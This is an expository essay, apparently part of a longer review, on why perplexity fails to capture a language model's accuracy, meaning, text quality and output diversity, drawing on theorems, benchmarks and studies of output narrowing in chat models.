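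Fang and colleagues considered whether the averaging or the logarithmic score itself caused the mismatch, and blamed the averaging. Veličković and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, argue that both are at fault, and they support their claim about averaging with a mathematical proof.

The proof concerns a transformer that reads a string of zeros and ones and copies it, choosing the more probable bit at every step. Suppose that for some infinite string α, the model correctly copies the first n bits for every n. Suppose also that it does so confidently, meaning that it always gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2 + ε, for a fixed margin ε that doesn't depend on n. Then, for every sufficiently large n, there is another string β of n bits that the model copies wrongly, although its perplexity on β is almost the same as on the first n bits of α. The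 difference in perplexity approaches zero as n grows.

The proof relies on a property called continuity, which *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) established for a large class of transformers. If the last token stays the same, then for every ε there is a fraction δ such that changing less than that fraction of the input tokens moves the predicted probabilities by at most ε. The fraction δ depends on the model but not on the input's length. Roughly, this holds because each attention layer computes a weighted average over the preceding tokens. If no token's weight can grow without limit relative to the others, a small fraction of the tokens can change the average only slightly. The last token is an exception because it also feeds into the prediction directly.

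The rest takes only a few steps:

1. Make β by flipping a single bit of α. In a string of n bits, this changes at most a fraction 1/n of the input.
2. Once n is large enough, 1/n is below δ, so no probability moves by more than ε. The bit from α had a probability above 1/2 + ε and therefore still has more than 1/2.
3. Shown β, the model writes out α. It gets the flipped bit wrong.
4. The perplexity on β includes one large surprisal, for the flipped bit, but the average divides it by n. The surprisals of the other bits barely change.

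The flipped bit affects perplexity less as the string gets longer. Suppose the model gives each bit it writes a probability of 0.999, so the flipped bit gets 0.001. Its perplexity on α is 1.0010 at any length. Its perplexity on β is 1.073 if the string has 100 bits, and 1.0017 if it has 10,000.

The failure is also hard to correct by training. Veličković and colleagues show that if the loss on α approaches zero as the string gets longer, the gradient of the loss on β approaches zero too. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model, so training on β, the string the model gets wrong, would correct almost nothing.

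The argument depends on the model being confident. A transformer of this class could copy every string correctly only if the probability it gave the correct bit fell towards 1/2 as the strings grew, because flipping any bit must reverse the prediction but barely changes the probabilities. Its perplexity would then rise towards 2, the same as for a coin toss, even though it never made a mistake.

### How far the theorem reaches

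Pasten and colleagues looked for signs of continuity in real models. In one test, they gave several models a row of 190 zeros to continue, along with 100 altered versions. Changing one digit never changed any model's predicted next digit. In a more practical test, they asked models whether short Python functions would run without syntax errors, using 100 pairs of prompts that were identical except for one token that broke the code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models changed their answers more often than smaller ones.

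These results fit the theorem but can't confirm that continuity is the cause. A model may overlook a syntax error because it is bad at finding them, and nobody knows the value of δ for any of these models. If δ is one in a million, the guarantee applies only to strings of more than a million bits, which are far longer than the prompts in these tests. Pasten and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be quite small, but argue that the effects may still matter at practical lengths.

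The theorem covers transformers whose representation of position stays within fixed bounds, as it does in the widely used rotary method. It doesn't cover models that sharpen their attention or write out more reasoning steps as the input gets longer. Pasten and colleagues found that sharpening attention in this way made models markedly more sensitive to small alterations.

The copying result also uses a demanding standard of correctness. A copy with one wrong bit in 10,000 is 99.99% right, and a low perplexity reflects that accurately. The wrong bit could be noise in a photograph or the sign of a bank balance, so whether it matters depends on the use. The theorem shows only that some failing string exists, not that such strings are common. It also compares two inputs to the same model, so it does not by itself show that perplexity would lead anyone to choose the worse of two models.

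### Accuracy and confidence

That is the subject of the second argument by Veličković and colleagues, which holds even when all tokens matter equally. Consider a model that chooses between two answers. It is right a fraction a of the time, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. When it is right, the correct answer has probability c. When it is wrong, the correct answer has probability 1 − c. The average surprisal is therefore

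log-perplexity = −a log(c) − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Here are four such models:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.60 |
| 85% | 85% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.38 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.70 |

The model in the first row is right more often than the one in the second, but its perplexity is worse. Each of its mistakes adds −ln(0.01), or 4.6 nats, to its total loss, while each of the second model's mistakes adds 1.9 nats. At 99% confidence, a model needs an accuracy of 91.0% to match the second model's perplexity, and at 99.9% confidence it needs 93.9%. As confidence approaches certainty, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

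The last row shows the opposite problem. The most accurate of the four models has the worst perplexity because its confidence is too low. If its developers raised its confidence and its accuracy fell from 95% to 85% in the process, it could match the model in the second row, which has a better perplexity. Veličković and colleagues call such cases an "unjustified free lunch".

A good reply to this argument is that a score for probabilities should get worse when the probabilities are wrong. Anyone who bet at the odds of a model that claims 99% confidence but is wrong one time in ten would lose money. By the identity from the beginning, the first model's log-perplexity splits into two parts. About 0.33 nats is the entropy of an outcome that happens 90% of the time, which even a calibrated forecast at this accuracy would incur. The other 0.14 nats is a KL divergence, the penalty for claiming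 99% when the true figure is 90%. The model in the third row gives the same answers but states its confidence correctly, and it has the best perplexity in the table. The first model's poor score is therefore justified, and its developers can fix it by rescaling the model's probabilities without changing any answers.

The reply defends perplexity as a measure of probabilities, but doesn't show that it measures accuracy. Which of the two matters depends on how people use the model. If they use its confidence to decide when a human should help, that confidence needs to be right. Someone who only reads the top answer would be better off with the first model than with the second, regardless of their perplexities.

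To find out how often perplexity and accuracy disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They used training strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps, and tested the copies on new strings. On strings of the trained lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the copy with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities and was also among the most confident.

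This result comes from one small model on a task that transformers are known to find difficult at unfamiliar lengths, so it does not show how often the reversal happens in large language models. It does show that the reversal can be expected where a model's confidence stops rising with its accuracy. The two grew together on familiar strings, but on longer ones the model's confidence was no longer justified, and a developer who chose by perplexity would have discarded the most accurate copy.

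## Why perplexity does not measure meaning

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to each actual next token, not on how it divides the rest among the alternatives. Suppose a text reads "The concert will begin at eight", and two models each give "begin" a probability of 0.3. One gives 0.6 to "start" and the other gives 0.6 to "end". The first model has put 90% of its probability on the right meaning and the second only 30%, but the surprisal is 1.7 bits for both. Giving important tokens more weight would not fix this, because the two models would still score the same on "begin".

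### The cost of choosing words

Suppose that a model gives a certain meaning a total probability of p, and that there are k equally likely ways to word it. Each wording then has a probability of p/k, and its surprisal is

−log(p/k) = −log p + log k

The term log k is the number of bits added by the choice of wording. With eight possible wordings it is 3 bits, even if the model gave the intended meaning a probability of 1. In a sentence of ten tokens, those 3 bits multiply the perplexity by 2 to the power of 0.3, or about 1.23.

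Real wordings are rarely equally likely, but the surprisal still splits in the same way, as long as each text has only one meaning in its context:

surprisal of the text = surprisal of its meaning + surprisal of the wording, given the meaning

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives the text, which is the probability of the meaning multiplied by the probability of the wording given that meaning. If one model gives the writer's meaning a probability of 0.9 and the wording one ninth, the text has a probability of 0.1. If another model gives the meaning only 0.2 but the wording one half, the text also has a probability of 0.1. The two models get the same perplexity, although the second gave most of its probability to other meanings. A model can therefore lower its held-out perplexity just by learning a newspaper's house style, such as whether it prints "per cent" or "%".

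A language model can assign very different probabilities to phrases that mean nearly the same thing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 score two explanations of why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM". Their log-probabilities were about −16 and −20. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3 rated the first about 55 times as likely as the second.

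Two sentences with opposite meanings can have almost the same perplexity. Suppose a model gives "now" a probability of 0.10 in "The patient is now contagious" and "not" a probability of 0.12 in "The patient is not contagious", and each of the other words has the same probability in both sentences. The total surprisals differ by ln(1.2), or 0.18 nats, compared with 4 nats for the two closing times. Over five tokens, the perplexities differ by less than 4%.

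### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues studied how wording affects multiple-choice tests of language models. A common method is to compute the probability of each option and count the most probable one as the model's answer. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may be the most probable option. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because different strings (surface forms) with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "Canada" first when the other option was "U.S. of A.".

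Their remedy is to divide out how common each wording is:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", without the question. A rare wording has a low probability after either the question or the neutral prompt, so its rarity largely cancels out. At every model size, this score was the best or joint best on more than 60% of the 16 test sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another science test, ARC Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

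To check that competing wordings were the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a test of cause and effect. Instead of scoring the two explanations after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after each explanation. The scored string is then always the same, so no wordings compete. Its log-probability was about −12 after both "3 AM" and "3:30AM", which was higher than after a wrong explanation that had outscored the correct one in the original order. The evidence from the whole test is weaker: plain probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight model sizes, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. If competition were the main source of error, removing it should have helped more consistently.

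Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between synonyms can't change a model's answer if the probability outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.1 is left for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would reach only 0.45, still below 0.55.

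Showing the model the options in the prompt moves nearly all the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition between synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers of the instruction-tuned models in the study. But two of the six models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on the options. Synonyms are therefore only one of several reasons why the most probable option can be wrong. Ordinary text, however, has no list of options to show the model, so wording still affects the perplexity score.

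### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure that removes the choice of words. It applies to a model's own answers to a question and has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Group together the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues call the result semantic entropy:

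semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here c stands for a meaning, and P(c) is the total probability of all the answers that express it. Two answers go in the same group if a second, smaller model classifies each as implying the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked this method against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

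In their worked example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Grouping answers with the same meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. The difference of about 0.6 nats comes entirely from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy would have stayed at 0.94 nats after grouping.

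Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to find answers that are likely to be wrong, mainly what they call confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared several warning signals by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping therefore recovers information that differences in wording had obscured.

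Semantic entropy still depends on how finely the grouping separates meanings. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and it gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The grouping treated these as different meanings, so the score wrongly indicated a confabulation. It also can't detect consistent errors, because a model that gives the same false answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argued that the original proposal lacked a proper theoretical foundation, and derived the measure from the theory of uncertainty in classification.

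Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so it can't simply replace perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a given text. Semantic entropy also needs a separate model to judge which answers mean the same thing, because token probabilities alone don't contain that information.

### Perplexity as a score for a single text

Researchers also use generative perplexity to judge whether a single text is fluent or well written. The calculation uses no reference text, so it does not take into account what the text was supposed to say. A fluent translation of the wrong sentence can get a good score. Scores such as BLEU, which count the words a text shares with a reference, do compare it with the intended content, but Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) note in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* that these scores can penalise valid paraphrases.

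In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), Wang, Deng and colleagues tested perplexity as a quality score on 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated as good. They scored the texts with GPT-2 Large and then damaged them by repeating their last few tokens. A useful quality score should get worse after such damage.

| Change to the text | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
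|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last ten tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

In the second row, mean perplexity fell by almost half even though perplexity rose for most texts, because a few texts with extremely high scores dominate the mean. The result for longer repetitions doesn't depend on such outliers, since perplexity fell for every text when the last ten tokens appeared 12 more times.

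A model can predict copied tokens almost perfectly. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 50, and someone appends 120 copied tokens with a perplexity of 1.1. The total surprisal rises slightly, from 391 to 403 nats, but the average now covers 220 tokens, so the perplexity falls to about 6.2. Adding tokens can never reduce a text's total surprisal, but it can bring the perplexity arbitrarily close to 1. A generator can therefore lower the perplexity of its output by repeating itself.

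Shorter texts also tended to score worse, as in Paloma. Wang and colleagues scored two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero separately and got perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9. When they scored the sentences together, so that the first served as context for the second, the perplexity was 60.6.

Punctuation also affects perplexity. Removing only the last punctuation mark raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280, though the choice of texts probably exaggerates the problem. The sample includes section headings, which the data set encloses in equals signs, and removing the final sign leaves the heading visibly broken. One heading's perplexity rose from 953 to 1,871. For an ordinary sentence in the study's examples, removing the full stop instead lowered the perplexity from 140 to 107.

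Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found similar problems in text from models that they had pushed towards a particular topic, for example by adjusting the models' internal activity. They computed perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. These are their example texts, in which the intended topic was carrots:

| Generated text | Perplexity |
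|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two simple sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text has the best score, and a grammatical question has the worst. The question is short, so its unusual last word has a large effect on the average.

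Macocco and colleagues also compared perplexity with fluency ratings across 48 combinations of models and methods, with 1,000 texts for each. A large language model gave the ratings, which agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own. The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. A simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

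Perplexity can have a correlation of 0 without being random noise. Fluent prose and repetition both scored low, while garbled and original writing both scored high. Counting distinct words worked well because repetition was these models' main failure. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the count would work as well for methods that do subtler damage.

Perplexity is also a weak predictor of how readers rate coherent text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 100 short stories by humans and 100 by AI models on 11 qualities. The strongest correlation with perplexity was −0.23, for how effective the story was. Readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories, but perplexity would be little help in picking out the good ones.

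### Topic models that predict better but make less sense

Repetition is less of a problem for held-out perplexity, because people wrote the text and every model scores the same words. The best-known evidence that better prediction can come with less meaningful content is from topic models, an older kind of model that describes each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and one might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". Researchers often chose between topic models by held-out likelihood, which ranks them in the same order as perplexity, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

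Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They trained three types of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They showed people the five most probable words of a topic, mixed with an "intruder" from another topic, and asked which word didn't belong. Eight people judged each set. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the words of a topic have nothing in common, people can only guess.

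The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its log-likelihood per word corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,615, compared with 1,680 and 1,695 for the other two models. But people were least reliable at spotting the intruders in its topics, so by this test its topics were the least coherent.

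The size of the conflict depends on how prediction is measured. The correlated model had the best likelihood in only three of the six comparisons, but it led in five when measured by the average rank it gave to the words that actually appeared. The differences in likelihood were also small. Chang and colleagues suggest that the intruder test may have been harder for this model, because an intruder could come from a closely related topic. The experiment shows that researchers can't assume a model that predicts well will produce coherent topics. It is only indirect evidence about modern language models, which don't produce lists of topics.

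### Whether the right words cause the difference

Researchers often test modern models by comparing the perplexity of two sentences that differ in a crucial word. If the acceptable sentence has the lower perplexity, they may conclude that the model has detected the problem in the other one. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* tested this conclusion with its token-by-token method on four open models with three to seven billion parameters. One pair is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each prompt labels one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical, and the prompt with the correct labels should have the lower perplexity, mainly because of the two pronouns.

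The models often preferred the correct prompt, but how often they did so was unrelated to how much of the difference in perplexity came from the crucial words. Those words accounted for nearly all of the difference in pairs that test for ambiguity. In pairs that test pronouns, stereotypes or whether a noun can be the subject of an action, the study reports that they accounted for at most about half. Some of the rest came from the full stops at the ends of the sentences.

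The limit of one half is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure behind it averages the shares of the crucial tokens instead of adding them. With two such tokens, "himself" and "herself", the average would be one half even if together they accounted for the entire difference. The study's control task fits this explanation. It used made-up words with one real word among them. That word should have caused the whole difference, but the measure still peaked at about 0.5 to 0.6.

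The study also uses the inverse of each token's probability instead of its surprisal, which gives rare tokens far more influence. A drop in probability from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as a difference of 500, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as 2, although both add exactly one bit of surprisal. A difference on other words also doesn't have to mean that the model used the wrong cue. Replacing "rich" with "poor" changes what a reader expects from the rest of the sentence, so the later probabilities should change too. The finding that accuracy and the share of the crucial words are unrelated doesn't depend on the averaging. It means that a model's correct preference between two sentences isn't enough to show why the model has that preference.

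### When predicting a word requires understanding

Perplexity does not isolate meaning, but still partly depends on it. The surprisal of a text includes the surprisal of its meaning, so a model that can predict the meaning a writer is about to express has an advantage over one that can't, and for some words this advantage is decisive.

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues built a test from such words in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016). In one passage, a woman hands a man something and tells him to "click the shutter". In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", which is the missing word. Someone who sees only that sentence could think of many other objects. In another passage, the narrator enjoys a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water, which "almost made up for the lack of" coffee. The missing word, "coffee", does not appear earlier in the passage, so the reader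 has to know what people usually drink at breakfast.

Paperno and colleagues took the passages from unpublished novels, so that a model could not rely on knowledge of famous books. They first removed every passage whose last word was too easy for any of four simple language models. The rest had to pass three checks:

1. One person guessed the last word correctly after reading the whole passage.
2. A second person did the same.
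3. Up to ten other people, with three guesses each, all failed when they saw only the last sentence.

About one passage in 25 passed, leaving 10,022 passages with an average length of about 75 tokens. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 1% of the words right, though later models exceeded that long ago.

The selection removes much of the effect of word choice on the score. Two people had to guess the author's exact word, so passages with several equally natural endings mostly dropped out. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms but found it too hard to decide which ones fit. The test also scores only the last word, so predictable words elsewhere in the passage can't hide a failure. The probability of a single token is therefore good evidence of whether a model has followed the story.

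The test still isn't conclusive. In more than 80% of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, and almost half of the missing words are names. A model could get some of them right by picking a name mentioned earlier, although it would still have to choose the right one. The test also doesn't represent ordinary text, where few words depend on the wider story in this way.

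## What held-out perplexity says about the variety of a model's output

A model can write good texts that are all alike. Held-out perplexity accounts for this problem at least partly, though critics sometimes say that perplexity ignores it altogether. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) makes the opposite complaint, that perplexity "captures diversity but not quality".

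The reason is the direction of the KL divergence. D(P‖Q) averages over human text, so each kind of text counts as often as people write it. If the model gives one kind almost no probability, its surprisal on that kind is very large. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a perfect model that loses the ability to produce one sentence in the test set. Its perplexity becomes infinite, although the model is otherwise almost unchanged.

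Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed this effect by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters, which it was too simple to match. Minimising the KL divergence produced a wide distribution that covered all the clusters and much of the empty space between them. Minimising either of two other measures of distance produced a narrow one that fitted a single cluster and ignored the rest. Training on cross-entropy therefore pushes a model to cover all human text, even if it also gives some probability to text that nobody would write. The reversed divergence, which is part of generative perplexity, does not push a model to cover all human text.

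### How little a missing kind of text costs

The penalty exists, but it can be tiny. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of all documents are of kind A and half are of kind B. A model predicts perfectly within each kind, but it starts a B document only 1% of the time. Its extra surprisal per document is

½ ln(0.5/0.99) + ½ ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats

Spread over 1,000 tokens, this adds 0.0016 nats per token and raises perplexity by 0.16%, for example from 10 to 10.016, even though 99% of the model's output is of kind A. If the model started a B document only once in a million times, its perplexity would still rise by only 0.62%. By comparison, overlapping the input windows changed GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 15%.

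The penalty is so small because it applies only once per document. A few words are enough to show that a text is of kind B, and from then on the model's predictions are perfect. The model would also continue a B document well if a user supplied the opening, so its output is narrow only when it has to choose the kind itself.

Assuming perfect prediction within B is generous. A real model that rarely writes B may have seen little of it, and would then predict it badly throughout, as the web-trained model in Paloma did with arXiv papers. Held-out perplexity can reveal this missing knowledge, at least if the evaluator scores each kind of text separately. It is much less sensitive when a model knows a kind of text but seldom produces it.

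Theis and colleagues present a more extreme case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model P and a source of noise N, and mix them so that 99% of the output is noise. The mixture gives every text at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it, so

−log[0.01 P(x) + 0.99 N(x)] ≤ −log P(x) + log 100

The mixture loses at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, per text, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens, that raises perplexity by at most 0.46%. The original argument was about images, where the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats for a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels.

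A mixture that mostly writes noise can still predict well because it is scored on real text. After a few words of real text, noise is a very unlikely explanation for them, so nearly all the weight in the next prediction shifts to the good model. When the mixture writes its own text, it usually starts with noise, which makes more noise likely.

The opposite failure is also possible, since a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but predicts new ones badly. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent". That is true across all possible models, but not necessarily across the ones people build. They cite a study that found a correlation between the two among image models trained to minimise the KL divergence. Base models have the same training objective, so a low perplexity is some evidence of good output, but it can't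 rule out these failures.

### Whether good answers keep usable probability

For some uses, a rare good answer is enough. If a program can check answers automatically, a user can draw N answers from a model and keep the best one, a method called best-of-N. It works if good answers are likely enough to turn up within N attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this, the coverage profile:

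Cov_N = the probability that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N, for a text x drawn from P

The coverage profile is the share of human text to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of log P(x)/Q(x) over human text, where P(x) is the text's probability under the human distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the model. The coverage profile measures how often that log ratio is large. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

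The average loss does not distinguish the model in the A and B example from a very different one. The table compares it with another invented model, which writes perfect human text a fifth of the time and noise otherwise. This second model produces each human document a fifth as often as it should, so it loses ln 5 nats, or about 1.61, the same as the first model.

| | Mostly A | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
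| Output of kind A | 99% | 10% |
| Output of kind B | 1% | 10% |
| Noise | 0% | 80% |
| Extra surprisal per document | 1.61 nats | 1.61 nats |
| Human documents made at least ten times too rare (Cov₁₀) | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one B document in ten attempts | 10% | 65% |

The two models have almost the same perplexity. The one that mostly writes noise is better for someone who needs a B document and can recognise one, but the other is better for someone who reads only one output.

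Chen and colleagues also trained models on a synthetic reasoning task about graphs and measured the KL divergence, the coverage profile and the success of best-of-N as training went on. The divergence fell throughout, but coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor with many, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was then not the best one to choose.

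Length adds to the problem. A low divergence does guarantee some coverage, since

Cov_N ≤ D(P‖Q) / ln(N/e)

but D here is the divergence for a whole text, which generally grows with the number of tokens. If a model loses 0.05 nats per token, it loses 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The formula then guarantees nothing unless N exceeds about 10²². In the graph task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same.

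Cross-entropy can also make a model look worse than it is. If an outcome is so rare that it never occurs in the training data, and the model gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite even though coverage fails only for that outcome. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. So cross-entropy can be a good training objective but a poor way to choose between the resulting models. Coverage is hard to use as a replacement because nobody can compute P(x) for human text. Chen and colleagues propose selecting models by pairwise comparisons instead.

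### The model and the sampling procedure

So far, we have assumed that the output follows the model's probabilities exactly. In practice, users read the output of a generator, which combines a trained model with a sampling procedure that turns the model's predictions into text. Held-out perplexity measures only the model's predictions, not the effect of the sampling procedure.

Suppose a model gives three possible one-word replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces the first reply every time. Sampling commonly uses a temperature t, which means raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three replies come up 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. The model's held-out perplexity is the same however the reply is chosen, because evaluators compute it from the original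 probabilities.

Hashimoto and colleagues criticised a common practice that obscured this difference. Researchers reported a model's perplexity as evidence of variety, and human ratings of its beam search output as evidence of quality. Beam search looks for a highly probable text and gives very uniform output, so the two results came from different generators. Reporting them together created the "illusion" of one system that was both varied and good.

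To measure both properties on the same generator, they trained a classifier to tell human sentences from generated ones. It used the model's log-probability per word and the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical each sentence was. From its errors they derived a quality score and a diversity score, where 1 means no detectable defect. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 had these effects:

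| Task | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.58 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.34 |
| Replies on Reddit | 0.56 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.57 |

Someone using human ratings alone would have chosen the lower temperature, and held-out perplexity would not have changed. Each score is based on only 100 human and 100 generated sentences, but the differences are large.

### Evidence of narrow output in chat models

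Chat models often give narrow output even without greedy decoding. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 open-ended prompts, sampling ten answers to each at a temperature of 1. A classifier trained on human judgements counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would gain from seeing the other. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers printed in the paper, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars.

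Larger models often gave less varied answers. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave 6.74 different answers, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion gave 3.20. Larger base models usually have lower perplexity, so variety tended to fall where one would expect perplexity to improve. But some of the small models' variety was of little use. The one-billion-parameter model scored 2.81 for novelty and quality combined, compared with 3.39 for the largest model.

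The classifier agreed with people on only 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate. The models could also give answers that they rarely produced in independent attempts. When three of them saw their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) found that different models also give similar responses. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries from each of more than 70 models. To measure similarity, they converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content, and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same query was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

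Judging these figures requires knowing how similar varied answers usually are. Responses to unrelated queries have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same query share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same query with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But neither study compared the models with people, who may also repeat each other.

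Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. A language model labelled 2,150 of the original responses and classed 90.2% as using the river metaphor and only 3.3% as using weaving. The responses therefore did not form two main groups, but one metaphor was even more dominant than Jiang and colleagues had suggested.

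*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. Each of 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees they named, while 31% of US students gave it as their first answer in a survey from around 2004. Across 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer's share averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. Models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20, and the main exception was countries, because most of the students named their own. The comparison is not exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave only one.

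The census also shows how much the sampling procedure matters. WizardLM-2's answers had been among the most different from other models' answers, but when Parikh repeated the census at a temperature of 0, they became the most similar. The services behind 47 of the 105 models ignored the temperature setting, so users can't always control the sampling.

### Where in training the narrowing happens

A base model's held-out perplexity is a poor guide to the variety of a chat model's output if later training narrows that output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through several kinds of later training. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 outputs for the same prompt differed in meaning. The final instruction-following version kept 34% of the base model's variety, and a version trained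 to reason step by step kept 38%. Versions made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers, kept 93%.

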